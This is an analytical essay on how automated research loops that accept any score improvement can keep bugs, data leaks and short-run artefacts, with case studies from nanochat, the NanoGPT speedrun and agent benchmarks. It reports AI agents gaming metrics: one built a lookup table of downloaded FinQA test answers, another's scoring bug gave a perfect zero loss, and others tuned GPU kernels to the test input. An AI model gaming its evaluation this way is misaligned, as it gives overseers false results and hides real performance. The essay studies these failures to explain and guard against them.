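A defect can raise the score in two ways. It can corrupt the measurement, producing a false gain in which the score improves but the model does not. It can also be a real mistake in the training code that happens to help under the loop's own conditions, such as its short runs, its hardware or the other bugs already in the pipeline. The model then performs better, but this local gain disappears or reverses when the conditions change. An independent evaluation catches most false gains, but it misses a local gain if it tests a model from the same five-minute run. Detecting a local gain requires changing the conditions, for example by training for longer.

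### A perfect loss of zero

Hambardzumyan and colleagues print the code behind a false gain that a research agent produced while working on a past competition about Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. For each comparison, a program had to give the probabilities of a win for the first chatbot, a win for the second, and a tie. The agent measured its progress by log-loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the program gave to the outcome that occurred. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always gives each outcome a probability of one third scores ln 3, or about 1.10.

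The data recorded each outcome in three columns, winner_model_a, winner_model_b and winner_tie, with a 1 in the column that applied. To get a single label per row, the agent called idxmax, which finds the column with the largest value. The agent's comment on that line gave the expected labels as 0, 1 and 2, but idxmax returns the column's name, not its position, so the labels were strings such as "winner_model_b".

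The agent then passed these text labels to log_loss, a scoring function from the library scikit-learn, along with a list of the possible labels, [0, 1, 2]. None of the text labels matched a number on the list, so the function had no −ln p terms to add up. It returned 0.0 instead of raising an error.

A small demonstration in the paper uses three comparisons, each with the probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The winners were the second chatbot, the first and the second, so the correct loss is −ln 0.3, about 1.20, which is worse than giving each outcome a probability of one third. The function returned 0.0 here too.

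The search ranked this solution as its best candidate, although its model was unremarkable. Its score was 0, and log-loss cannot fall below zero, so no later candidate could beat it. A candidate that only corrected the labels would have raised the score to about 1, which looks like a large regression. A single bug of this kind can end all progress in a greedy search, because the acceptance rule will keep the buggy solution for as long as the search continues.

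The code contradicts the agent's own comment, so this is a bug on any reading. It was possible only because the agent wrote the scoring code itself. Karpathy's loop prevents that by keeping the scoring file fixed, and the hidden evaluation that Hambardzumyan and colleagues built also prevents it.

People write faulty scoring code as well. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, audited HAL and tau2-bench, two carefully maintained public rankings of AI agents. On tasks that touch the database in an airline customer-service benchmark, a general-purpose agent scored 13 points lower than a program built for that benchmark. The general agent often ended its conversations in a way that didn't trigger grading, so about half of its episodes went ungraded and counted as failures. When Liu graded those episodes by the benchmark's rule, the overall gap closed. In another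 case, a faulty check misread four files and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without printing an error.

Both of these errors lowered a score. If an edit in an accept-if-better loop had introduced either one, the loop would have reverted that edit. Such a loop more easily keeps errors that raise the score, so even if mistakes in evaluation code were equally likely to raise or lower it, most of the large ones left after a hundred edits would raise it. A public ranking doesn't select errors this way, so errors in either direction can stay until someone notices them. The maintainers of HAL confirmed the three errors in their ranking within five weeks.

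### Which leaks a loop would keep

A score can also be false when the scoring code is correct, because information has leaked from the evaluation into training. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) cites Kapoor and Narayanan's count of 294 affected papers by human researchers in 17 fields. One frequent cause is preparing the data before splitting it into training and test parts. The remedy is well known, but published code rarely includes it. The count doesn't give a rate, because it doesn't include how many papers had no leak, but it shows that leakage isn't unique to agents.

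Leaks differ greatly in how much they raise the score. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) measured this on eight datasets with three families of models, varying the leak while holding the data, the split and the metric fixed. Two leaks used test rows only to rescale columns or fill in missing values. A third put copies of test rows in the training data. The last two used test labels, one to choose which columns to keep and the other to replace each category, such as a postcode, with its average label. The leaks that used labels or copied test rows inflated scores the most and the most consistently.

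An accept-if-better rule would accept these leaks more often the more they raise the score. A leak through rescaling would often change the score by less than the noise, so the rule would accept it about as often as an edit that has no effect. The rule could accept a leak through labels or copied rows nearly every time.

How much a leak inflates the score also depends on the type of model. Copied rows inflated the score most for random forests, which combine many decision trees. Leaked column selection had more effect on logistic regression and on k-nearest neighbors, which classifies a case by looking at similar ones. A leak can therefore distort later decisions. If copied rows are already in the pipeline, an edit that switches from logistic regression to a random forest gets an undeserved increase in score, because the copies inflate the forest's score more.

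*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* describes a sharper version of this problem in its audit of a benchmark for predicting which customers will leave a telephone company. Because few customers leave, developers often use SMOTE, which creates extra examples of the rare class by blending similar real ones. If they do this before splitting the data, a blended example can end up in the training set while one of the real examples it was made from ends up in the test set. The audit ran the same faulty order of steps with SMOTE and with class weights, which make errors on rare examples count for more, and found that only SMOTE inflated the score.

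In a tuning loop, an agent could introduce the faulty order as a masked bug while the pipeline used class weights, without lowering the score. A later edit that replaced the weights with SMOTE would then produce a large false gain. A reviewer who looked only at that edit would see a standard technique and find nothing wrong.

### Searches that find leaks without looking for them

Even a simple search can select a leak. *LeakBench* (2026) tests systems that build models for clinical prediction, where a leaking variable is one whose value becomes known only after the moment of prediction. One system was a greedy forward search, which adds variables one at a time and keeps those that raise the validation score. It selected leaking variables, though it had no information about what a variable meant or when a hospital would record it. An automated tool that chose models by cross-validation, which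 averages scores over several splits of the data, also selected leaking variables.

Changing the goal of the search did not help. With the variables, the split and the stopping rule held fixed, the search picked every leaking variable in all ten seeds under both objectives. In a comparison on real hospital data, removing the leak halved the apparent score from 0.28 to 0.14. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model picks out rare cases (higher is better).

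*LeakBench* also tested four language models small enough to run locally, each with a neutral instruction and with one that pressed for accuracy. All eight combinations leaked, so leakage did not require pressure in the prompt. A stronger model, however, might know enough about hospital records to leave out the suspicious variables.

*Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (SnipVote, October 2026), a broader study with consistent results, tested agents on 220 data-science tasks. Most of their solutions had at least one methodological failure, such as leakage or improper validation. Stronger models and more elaborate agent software did not remove the problem. Leakage was also positively correlated with accuracy. If leaky solutions tend to score higher, a rule that keeps high-scoring solutions will tend to keep leaky ones.

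This evidence is weaker than it sounds because SnipVote's account consists of two machine-written summaries that give "most" instead of a percentage. The correlation could also arise because some tasks are both easy to solve and easy to leak on. Leaky solutions would then score high even if the leaks contributed little.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports failure rates for 800 runs, in which eight models each attempted 100 research tasks. It established circular validation, in which a result is tested against something that already depends on it, in 69.0 percent of the runs, discrepancies in the implementation in 72.1 percent, and use of unvetted data in 22.4 percent. These are very high rates of faulty work, but they do not show which edits a metric favored. They also cannot show that agents do worse than people, because no people attempted the same tasks.

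Unlike a greedy search over a fixed list of variables, a capable agent can go and fetch leaked data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found that five record-beating results had an unfair advantage, though the five differ a good deal. In one of them, on a set of questions about financial reports called FinQA, the agent downloaded the original project, extracted the answers to the test questions and built a lookup table. It used its trained model only for questions that the table did not cover. It scored a perfect 1.0, against a published best of 0.78.

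For WSC, a test of pronoun interpretation, the agent downloaded and trained on a dataset that its source labeled a validation set, but which this benchmark used as the test set. The agent may not have known this, so the leakage could be accidental, whereas the FinQA lookup table is hard to see as anything but metric gaming. An acceptance rule based only on the score treats the two alike. Hiding the labels inside the system did not prevent either case, because the answers were also on the public internet.

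Only one of the four FinQA runs beat the published best, and the four averaged 0.67. A rule that keeps the best of several attempts can select a cheating run even if only one attempt cheats. Of the six records without problems, five came from predicting molecular properties and ride demand, where the agent trained its models from scratch and had fewer shortcuts.

### A defect that pays off in five minutes

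A local gain doesn't require a leak. Suppose an agent in a loop like Karpathy's finds that each training step takes 250 milliseconds, 20 of which go to reading and preparing new text. It decides to load the text into memory once, before timing starts, and writes in its commit message that the model will now see the same data faster. But its code loads only the first file, which holds a billion tokens (the pieces a model splits text into), and goes back to the beginning of that file when it reaches the end.

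In five minutes, a run completes 1,200 steps at the old speed and about 1,304 at the new one. At half a million tokens per step, the faster run uses about 650 million tokens, so it never reaches the end of the first file. If that file resembles the others, the bug does no harm, and the model trains for 8.7 percent more steps.

Suppose that, at this stage of training, the loss falls by 0.05 bits per byte for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of steps, and that seed noise is 0.002. The edit then lowers the loss by 0.05 × ln(1304/1200), or about 0.0042, which is 2.1 times the seed noise. With one fresh run per version, it passes 93 percent of the time. An edit that restores the missing files and the old reading time passes 7 percent of the time.

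Someone then uses the winning code for a ten-hour run. The run makes about 157,000 steps on 78 billion tokens, so the network trains on the same file 78 times. The correct code would have made 144,000 steps on 72 billion tokens of new text, assuming the dataset is that large. A network trained on the same text that many times memorizes much of it and gains little from the later passes, so the correct code would almost certainly win despite making fewer steps.

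The same reasoning applies to any skipped work. If the work takes up a share f of each step, skipping it multiplies the number of steps by 1/(1 − f). Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a·N⁻ᵏ over N steps, where a and k are constants. For small f, the gain from the extra steps is then roughly

k · a · N⁻ᵏ · ln(1/(1 − f))

This gain shrinks as N grows, while the harm, here from repeated text, starts at zero and increases. At some run length the two are equal. A loop keeps the defect if its runs are shorter than that and rejects it if they are longer.

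A held-out metric would not expose the bug, because the five-minute model is better on this text and on any other. A longer run would expose it, as would a count of the distinct documents the model had seen, if anyone had recorded it.

A bug can also bring local gains through accidental regularization, for example by corrupting some of the inputs. This helps mainly when the dataset is small enough to memorize. In a five-minute run on a huge collection of text, where the network sees almost nothing twice, the same bug would probably only hurt. If the gain holds up on new data and in longer runs, though, it is hard to call it merely local, and it makes sense to keep the noise and rewrite it as a deliberate part of the method.

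A defect can also help by offsetting another. A pipeline with plain gradient descent might mistakenly use twice the intended learning rate α, which is too high for stable training. If a second bug halves every gradient g, the step becomes 2α · (g/2) = α · g, as the developers intended, and the score improves. In a correct pipeline, the loop would have rejected the second bug if halving the steps made training worse. Under Adam, the second bug would have brought almost no benefit, because a constant factor on the gradient cancels in the update.

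The published evidence is much stronger for false gains than for local gains in training code. Several agent systems have produced false gains, and the code of some is available. The evidence for local gains is mostly indirect. It shows that short runs can rank edits wrongly, but not that this has caused a loop to keep a training bug.

The nearest case is a correct change that initially lowered the score. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe their agent's work on a competition about magnetic interactions between atoms. The agent added a second training task, predicting the atoms' electric charges, to improve the main predictions. The score fell, and a greedy loop would have reverted the change. But according to the training logs, the run had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours available, and the loss was still falling. The agent kept the added task, enlarged the model and trained for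 much longer, which earned a bronze medal. Later versions reached silver and then gold. Because the model's size and training time also changed, the added task may explain only part of the improvement. Still, a rule that compared scores after 15 minutes would have discarded the version that led to a medal, and the same bias toward early scores can keep a harmful shortcut.

### Earlier searches with the same problem

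Both kinds of gain appeared in automated program repair more than a decade before agents edited training code. Repair tools of that period changed a faulty program at random, or by simple rules, until it passed its tests. The best-known tool, GenProg, was reported to have fixed 55 of 105 bugs. In 2015 Zichao Qi, Fan Long, Sara Achour and Martin Rinard examined these patches and found that for 37 of the 55 bugs, no patch produced the right output even on the tests GenProg had used. The scripts that ran the tests were also faulty, and some checked only whether a program had exited normally, not whether its output was right.

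That left 18 bugs with patches that passed the tests, and only two had a correct patch. Across the three tools in the study, the overwhelming majority of patches were equivalent to deleting functionality. If a feature crashes and no test requires it to work, removing the feature makes all the tests pass. An agent tuning a training loop by metrics has the same incentive to remove the loop's rarely used safeguards.

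Also in 2015, Edward Smith, Earl Barr, Claire Le Goues and Yuriy Brun tested patches on a second set of tests that the repair tools had not used. When the original program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break further tests as to fix them. Better test coverage during the repair led to better patches. The study also compared the tools with novice programmers, whereas most work on agents has no human comparison. The novices overfitted to their tests too, and the tools did no worse. This suggests that much of the problem comes from accepting any code that passes, whoever wrote it, though experienced developers might have done better.

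The analogy with training has limits. Those repair tools had little or no information about what a program was for, whereas a language model can read the comments and documentation. Tests also either pass or fail, so a repair tool does not have to handle seed noise.

In a well-known hardware example of a local gain, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex used an evolutionary search in the mid-1990s to configure a chip whose connections can be changed by software. The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone. The search loaded each candidate onto the real chip, measured how well it separated the tones, and bred new candidates from the better ones, without any model of how the chip worked.

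The final circuit worked very well and used remarkably few components. Some had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled them. It evidently relied on physical side effects within that piece of silicon. When he loaded the same design into a different part of the chip, its performance dropped.

Thompson's circuit worked and he measured it accurately, so the gain was real. Its dependence on one chip was not quite a defect, because he had deliberately left the search free to exploit the chip's physics. But it would have been a serious fault in a design meant for manufacture, and nothing in the search penalised it. Similarly, if a training loop always uses the same graphics processor and the same seed, nothing in the loop penalises changes that depend on them.

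### Selecting on a score that the agent cannot see

The strongest counterexample among agent loops is AIDE², the self-rewriting research agent of Srikanth and colleagues. Each version worked on a set of tasks and received a public score for its solutions. The outer loop selected which version to keep by a private grade, computed on data that the version under test was never shown, and did not use the public score. In the main run of 100 versions, the best private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

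The separation affected which rewrites were kept. In three such runs, about a quarter of the rewrites that were graded and rejected had beaten the incumbent on the public score, so a rule based on that score would have preferred them. Not all of these were false gains, because two noisy scores will sometimes disagree about versions that are equally good.

The table gives results, with one standard error, on the four outside benchmarks for the first version, the last version and an agent that people at the same company had developed over two years.

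| Benchmark | First version | Last version | Agent developed by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (data-science competitions) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

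The gains also appeared on other benchmarks with different scoring code, which suggests they were real. The weather result is the most striking because none of the selection tasks resembled the weather task, but it comes from one task with three runs per agent.

Changing the budget is a better test for local gains. Srikanth and colleagues repeated two of the benchmarks with $20 per run instead of $5, using the original language model and two stronger ones. The last version generally kept its advantage, but with the strongest model on MLE-Bench the difference was within one standard error. On ALE-Bench, part of the advantage arose because 48 runs of the first version stopped early when their prompts grew too long for the language model.

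Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, meaning a rise in the measured score without a matching rise in what the score should represent. They had the agents write faster kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor. The agents saw only how fast a kernel ran by itself on a fixed test input. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train three kinds of network. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 1.02 times as fast as the original in isolation but either crashed or lost more than half of that speedup inside the training program.

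By this definition, the first version hacked the reward in 21 of 38 cases (55 percent), the version from step 47 in 15 (39 percent) and the last version in 12 (32 percent). The agent developed by people did so in 39 percent. If the cases were independent, the drop from the first version to the last would be a little over two standard errors, but some kernels appear in more than one training program, so the evidence is weaker than that. The last version and the human-developed agent differ by only three cases, which could easily be chance.

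The definition is based on outcomes, regardless of motive. An agent that tuned its kernel to the test input without realizing that real training would use different inputs would still count as hacking the reward. Such a kernel is a local gain, because it is fast under the test conditions and slow or broken elsewhere. Even the last version produced one in nearly a third of the cases.

The private grade is a plausible cause of the decline, since a version that returned solutions tuned to the public score would get a low private grade, and a rewrite that curbed the habit would tend to pass. But the researchers did not repeat the run with selection on the public score, and they could not identify which rewrites lowered the rate. In the last version, every prompt for writing code also includes a fixed reminder that a private score will decide, along with a request for robust solutions. That instruction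 might reduce reward hacking under any acceptance rule.

Even so, the comparison with *LeakBench* helps to separate the effect of the rule from that of the agent. The greedy search there had no intentions and still chose every leaking variable, because those variables raised the score. AIDE² also kept whatever scored best, with a far more inventive agent, but ended with less reward hacking than it started with. The signal differed most between the two. An accept-if-better rule favours whatever raises its score, whether or not it is a defect, and many false gains have no advantage when the candidate cannot influence the score directly. The agent still matters because it determines which candidates the rule can choose from; a greedy search, for example, could not have downloaded the FinQA answers.

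One of AIDE²'s changes, a small patch in the last version, repaired the private scoring script for one task, which had crashed on all of its test cases whenever a single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues find it interesting that the system repaired the broken evaluation rather than exploiting it. But the fault had been lowering scores, so the system stood to score higher by repairing it. The log-loss bug is a harder test, because the honest repair there would have taken away the agent's perfect score.

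The private grade did not catch code that had no effect. The last version includes a rule meant to avoid solutions with a lucky high score. It penalizes each candidate according to its distance from the median m of the top candidates. Suppose the penalty is λ times that distance, with λ between 0 and 1. A candidate with score x above the median then gets (1 − λ)x + λm, and one below it gets (1 + λ)x − λm. Both expressions increase with x, so the candidate with the highest score still comes first. When the researchers replayed the rule on the runs from the outside benchmarks, it had never changed which candidate the agent selected. The rule had a stated purpose but no effect on any score, so it was a masked bug in the strict sense, and the loop had kept it.

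## When the search finds defects that people had missed

The best evidence for metric-driven search comes from nanochat, Karpathy's small public codebase for training a language model and turning it into a chatbot. In March 2026 he ran a private version of autoresearch on it for about two days. The agent tried about 700 changes, and about 20 of them lowered the validation loss. Karpathy has tuned neural networks by hand for two decades and had thought the code was in good shape, but several of the changes corrected oversights in it.

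The nanochat project tracks the record time for training a model with its code to match GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019. The model must score above 0.2565 on CORE, which combines 22 tests. Only training time counts, measured on eight H100 graphics processors. The agent worked on a 12-layer model that trains in about five minutes. When Karpathy applied the agent's changes to a 24-layer model, the record fell 11 percent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

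Most of the saving came from training on less text. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, which Karpathy writes himself, the two records used the same command except that he lowered the number of training tokens per parameter from 9.5 to 8.7. That change alone would cut the training time from 2.02 hours to about 1.85. The shorter run still reached a slightly lower validation loss, 0.71808 bits per byte compared with 0.71854.

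The improvement was real. Karpathy ran the new 24-layer code five times and averaged a CORE score of 0.2690, compared with 0.2571 over seven runs of the previous record's code. The search had not included models of that size, so these runs were also a fair test of whether the gains carried over to that size.

### What Karpathy had overlooked

One oversight concerned attention, the part of a language model that lets each position in a text collect information from earlier positions. The model computes a query for each position, and a key and a value for each earlier position. The dot product of the query and an earlier position's key gives a score s, and the model weights that position's value in proportion to exp(s).

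Nanochat normalizes queries and keys by rescaling each one to a fixed length. Many recent models do this because, as Raschka explains, attention scores that are too sharp or badly scaled can make training noisy. If each vector has d numbers and length √d, and the code divides the dot product by √d as usual, the score is √d · cos φ, where φ is the angle between query and key, so it cannot exceed √d.

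Suppose d is 128, one earlier word is relevant with cos φ = 0.5, and 1,000 others are irrelevant with cos φ = 0. The relevant word scores 5.66 and the others score 0, so it gets e^5.66 / (e^5.66 + 1000), or 22 percent, of the attention, and the irrelevant words get the other 78 percent. Karpathy described nanochat's attention as too diffuse in this sense.

A network can usually compensate for a wrong constant by adjusting its weights, but here the normalization cancels any growth in the weights that produce queries and keys. The usual remedy is to multiply by a scale factor after normalizing. Nanochat had no such factor until the agent added one. *Nanochat* (Wang, 2026), a walk-through of the later code, gives its value as 1.2. If it applies to both queries and keys, every score is multiplied by 1.44, and the relevant word's share in the example rises from 22 to 78 percent.

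Karpathy had also left the value embeddings without regularization. According to gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own*, he commented "oops". A value embedding is a learned vector for each token that the model adds to the values in attention, so that deeper layers still have direct information about the original token. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) credits Karpathy with a version that learns a separate table for each layer. In the 24-layer nanochat model, 12 layers each have a table of 32,768 vectors, with 1,536 numbers per vector. These tables hold about 600 million parameters, more than half of the model's total.

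Training learns a rare token's vector from the few noisy examples that contain the token. Without weight decay, that noise stays in the vector. Weight decay makes the vector fade toward zero unless new examples support it, while common tokens appear often enough for training to keep restoring their vectors.

The third oversight was in the betas of AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay directly to the parameters. The betas, β₁ and β₂, set how many past steps the running averages of the gradient and its square cover. An average with β = 0.999 covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, and one with β = 0.95 covers roughly the last 20. *The Loopy Era of AI* (sunil-dhaka, 2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that his own values were "all messed up".

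The betas matter especially for rare tokens. Suppose a token appears once after such a long absence that both averages have faded to almost zero. Adam goes on moving the token's vector for some steps afterward, because the average gradient fades gradually. The total movement from this one example is

α · (1 − β₁) / (√(1 − β₂) · (1 − β₁/√β₂))

With β₁ = 0.9, this is about 32 times the learning rate α if β₂ is 0.999, and about 6 times if β₂ is 0.95. These are common values, not necessarily nanochat's. The betas therefore determine how far one noisy example pushes the vector, and weight decay determines how quickly the push fades. This may be part of why Karpathy said on the podcast *No Priors* that the two settings interact.

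The agent also improved the weight decay schedule, the starting values of the parameters and the attention windows, which limit how far back some layers can look. The windows had been too short because Karpathy forgot to tune them.

Not all of these were bugs. The betas and the windows were poor hyperparameters rather than bugs, since the code did what Karpathy intended. The missing regularization is closer to a bug, because "oops" suggests he would have included it if he had thought of it. The missing scale factor is somewhere in between, because he chose a normalization without parameters but did not want diffuse attention. If each of these worsened the metric by more than seed noise, none was a masked bug in the strict sense.

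### Why months of tuning had not caught them

Karpathy had been working in much the same way as the agent. nanochat's introduction describes his routine for quick experiments, in which he changes something in the code, retrains a 12-layer model and checks whether the change helped. This routine compares each version only with the previous one, which had the same omissions.

Nothing looked wrong, either, since the normalization kept training stable, as intended, and the record time kept falling, from 3.04 hours on 29 January to 2.02 on 4 March. The largest of those gains came from a new dataset. With such large improvements available elsewhere, people had little reason to spend an afternoon checking a constant in the attention code. An agent running hundreds of experiments can be less selective about what it checks.

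This weakens the idea that curiosity gives people an extra way to detect defects. People get curious when something looks odd, and a loss curve that is slightly worse than it could be looks ordinary. But the run does not show that loops remove more defects than they add, because the same 20 changes could have introduced masked bugs.

### Repair and compensation

An edit can improve the score either by repairing a defect or by compensating for it, and the score alone doesn't show which happened. In the attention example, an agent could also raise the relevant word's share of attention by shortening the attention window, which removes competing words. The table gives that share in each case.

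| Irrelevant words in the window | No scale factor | Scale factor added (scores × 1.44) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 22% | 78% |
| 250 | 53% | 93% |

Shortening the window more than doubles the share, but it leaves the defect in place and stops the model from using anything outside the window. Adding the scale factor fixes the cause. Either edit could lower the loss, and a rule that accepts any improvement would keep whichever was tried first.

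The difference matters for later edits because the short window helps less once the scale factor is added, and a longer one may then be better. Nanochat had this combination of diffuse attention and short windows. The short windows may have partly compensated for the missing factor, though Karpathy says he forgot to tune them, which is enough to explain them. Testing the four combinations in the table on the real model would settle the question. If the longer window helps only when the scale factor is present, the short one had been compensating.

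Even the agent's edit is not a complete repair. It sets the scale factor to 1.2 because that value worked in the search, but the best value could depend on text length or model size. A learned scale factor would let training find the value for each model. The fixed value found with 12 layers also worked with 24, which is some evidence that it corrects a general problem.

### When a search can expose a defect

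A repair has to improve the score enough to stand out from noise. With validation loss, this is fairly easy to achieve. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible, repeated runs by snimu (2025) gave losses of 2.919 ± 0.001, so a repair that lowered the loss by 0.1 percent would be almost three times the noise. CORE is much noisier. The seven runs behind nanochat's 2.02-hour record scored between 0.251 and 0.268, with a standard deviation of about 2 percent of the average, and three of them fell below the GPT-2 threshold. A loop that accepted edits by CORE would have missed most of what Karpathy's agent found, because each of the 20 changes saved only about 0.6 percent of the training time if they contributed equally. Reusing the same seed can reveal even smaller differences, as many of the agents in Prime Intellect's speedrun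 discovered.

The loop also has to propose the right edit. Suppose one proposal in 200 is the repair, and the repair gains 2s, so the rule accepts it 92 percent of the time. Each trial then has a 0.46 percent chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in N trials is 1 − (1 − 0.0046)ᴺ. This is 24 percent after 60 trials and 96 percent after 700. Real proposals are not independent, because the agent reads earlier results, but running more trials clearly makes finding the repair much more likely.

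Finally, a small edit must improve the metric by itself. Adding the scale factor, for example, takes a line or two. A greedy loop will probably miss a defect that another setting already compensates for, unless the agent changes both at once.

The agent needed little understanding to meet these conditions. It had to know that a scale factor often follows a normalization, or just that the sharpness of attention can be adjusted, and both are standard knowledge in published papers and code. It did not have to diagnose diffuse attention first, because the edit would have scored well whatever the agent's reason for making it. Still, it needed more knowledge than a random search has. A program that changed characters at random would almost never write a working scale factor, and one that varied existing settings could not adjust a factor missing from the code.

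### Is it only hyperparameter tuning?

Much of the first run was ordinary tuning, and Karpathy said it was not groundbreaking research. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that critics saw it as little more than a rediscovery of AutoML, the automated search for better models and settings that companies have used for years. Karpathy replied that older methods of searching for network designs were far weaker than his agent, which writes arbitrary code and learns from previous experiments.

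For betas and learning rates, a standard method such as Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model of past results to choose the next settings, might well need fewer runs than an agent. But someone first has to list the settings to vary, and anyone who listed "attention scale factor" would probably have noticed that nanochat lacked one. The agent's advantage is largest for omissions, where there is no setting to tune.

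A second run cut the record from 1.80 hours to 1.65, a result RepoPilot dates to 14 March. Karpathy had told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, the code for the NanoGPT speedrun contest. The agent found more tuning changes, but also new components that helped. Smear mixes each token's representation with that of the previous token, and backout subtracts part of the network's halfway output before the final prediction. Both changed the architecture, but the agent had borrowed them. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* covers both as part of the contest's progress in 2025.

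In Backlist's *NanoGPT-Bench* summary, autoresearch and two commercial coding agents also mostly adjusted hyperparameters, and they recovered 9.3 percent of the progress that people had made on the same task. That figure is specific to those agents. In June 2026, CLS announced in *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system* that a system from the company Recursive had reached the state of the art on both nanochat and the NanoGPT speedrun.

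The objection matters less for masked bugs, because a forgotten regularizer is worth finding even if a more ordinary method could have found it. The more serious worry is that tuning tends to compensate for defects, because it adjusts existing settings.

### What agents have added to the NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun also allows a rough comparison between AI agents and people. In April 2026 METR reviewed the speedrun's history for the smaller of its two models. Since May 2024, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. An AI agent shares credit with a human for four of those records. With help from an AI coding tool, METR rated how hard each idea would have been to find, and placed all four in the shallow-to-moderate range. People had also produced deeper ideas, including Muon, an optimizer that developers of much larger models later adopted.

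The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because shallow and moderate ideas account for most of the total speedup, and METR found the agents' four records similar to recent human ones. Four records are too few to support a stronger conclusion, and public information does not cover failed attempts, the computing power used or how closely people directed the agents.

Station, one of the four agents, found a defect that fits the definition of a masked bug better than anything on Karpathy's list. The compiled version of the program silently ignored a setting called window_size, and people had missed this for months. Because the program departed from its own configuration, we can call this a bug without guessing what anyone intended.

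Searching by score alone would be a poor way to find such a bug. Changing an ignored setting does nothing, so the new score would differ from the old one only by noise, and an accept-if-better rule doesn't use that information. An agent has to investigate why the setting has no effect, or notice in the code that it is ignored. Station's discovery is therefore good evidence that an agent can find masked bugs, but weaker evidence that the acceptance rule helps.

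The speedrun and nanochat are also small. METR (2026) later called it plausible that agents can solve many toy problems well without being able to improve the highly optimized algorithms at the frontier. A defect in a frontier pipeline may be as simple as a missing scale factor, but nobody can run 700 full-size experiments to look for it.

### Defects outside the search's reach

A search cannot find a defect that has no effect on its in-loop metric, except by accident. The stray constant under Adam is one example, and a bug in code that the experiment never runs is another. Nanochat also fine-tunes its models for conversation and trains them by reinforcement learning, and a bug in either stage could not affect the validation loss of a five-minute pretraining run.

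Some problems appear only in larger models. Nanochat's batch size of half a million tokens suited a 12-layer model, but Karpathy found in February that a 26-layer model did better with a million. An agent experimenting only on the 12-layer model would have had no reason to change the batch size. The agent had changed normalization and attention windows, and choices about these can similarly look harmless on short texts but hurt a model when developers later extend it to long ones.

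The metric can also be wrong. *DecoderStack d24*, a model built on nanochat, corrects how the code counts bytes when it computes bits per byte. The correction raised the model's measured loss from 0.724316 to 0.724741. This increase is nearly as large as the difference in validation loss between the 2.02-hour and 1.80-hour records, but the error affects different versions by about the same amount, so comparing them would not expose it. If an agent could edit the evaluation, an accept-if-better loop would undo this correction, as it would have undone a repair of the log-loss bug.

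## How people and agents treat surprising results

The argument against accept-if-better loops depends on the claims that people investigate surprising results and that agents in these loops do not. But an expert can work with a defect for months without noticing anything odd, as Karpathy did with the attention settings he overlooked.

### Why a surprise can expose a masked bug

A result is surprising only when it differs from what someone expected. That expectation can be about any quantity, such as the loss before training starts, the time each step takes or the length of a model's answers. A surprise in one of these can therefore expose a masked bug even when the watched score looks normal.

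Some results are too good to be true, such as the log-loss of zero in the Chatbot Arena competition. That score would mean that a program had predicted every human vote with certainty. People disagree about which of two answers is better, so anyone who thought about the score would have known it was wrong.

Other results are surprising because of the shape of the loss curve. In the invented example of a pipeline that reads only its first file, which holds a billion tokens, a long run returns to the start of the file every 2,000 steps. The training loss would probably drop a little at each return, because the network has seen the text before. The final loss might be acceptable, but regular drops are hard to explain if all the text is supposed to be new.

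An unchanged score can also be surprising. Suppose a developer doubles the attention window and expects the score to improve by 4s, where s is again the seed noise of a single run, but the score stays exactly the same. Suppose also that about one setting in 20 never reaches the code that should use it. With one fresh run per version, the measured difference has a standard error of s√2, so a difference of zero is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely if the code ignores the setting as if the setting works as expected. This raises the probability that the code ignores it from 5 percent to 74 percent, which is a good reason to check the code. Station found a bug of this kind in the NanoGPT speedrun, where the compiled program ignored window_size.

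A vague expectation is much less useful. If the developer expects a gain of 4s with a standard deviation of 4s, the same result raises the probability to only 20 percent. Without any expectation, the developer learns only that the edit didn't help.

The agent in Karpathy's loop forms a hypothesis before each edit, but the acceptance rule uses only whether the score rose or fell. The loop therefore treats a gain ten times larger than the agent had reason to expect like any other gain. Investigating a surprising result would also take time without raising the score. If the agent investigated one result in ten and needed three extra five-minute runs each time, it would test about 77 edits a night instead of 100.

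### The advice practitioners gave

Practitioners were writing about surprising results long before agents ran experiments. In April 2018 Matthew Rahtz published *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, about rebuilding a system that learns a task by trial and error, guided by people who compare short clips of its behavior. He had planned for three months and needed about eight. He advised learning to notice confusion, the feeling that something doesn't fit, and following it up instead of starting another run. He also recommended thinking longer before each experiment, because a run could take hours and a wrong guess about a bug could waste a day.

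A year later Karpathy published *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, which warns that training fails silently. In one of his examples, a developer means to clip the gradient but clips the loss instead. If the code replaces every loss above a cap with the cap, the loss on a hard example is constant, so its gradient is zero. The network learns nothing from such examples but may still do reasonably well on the rest.

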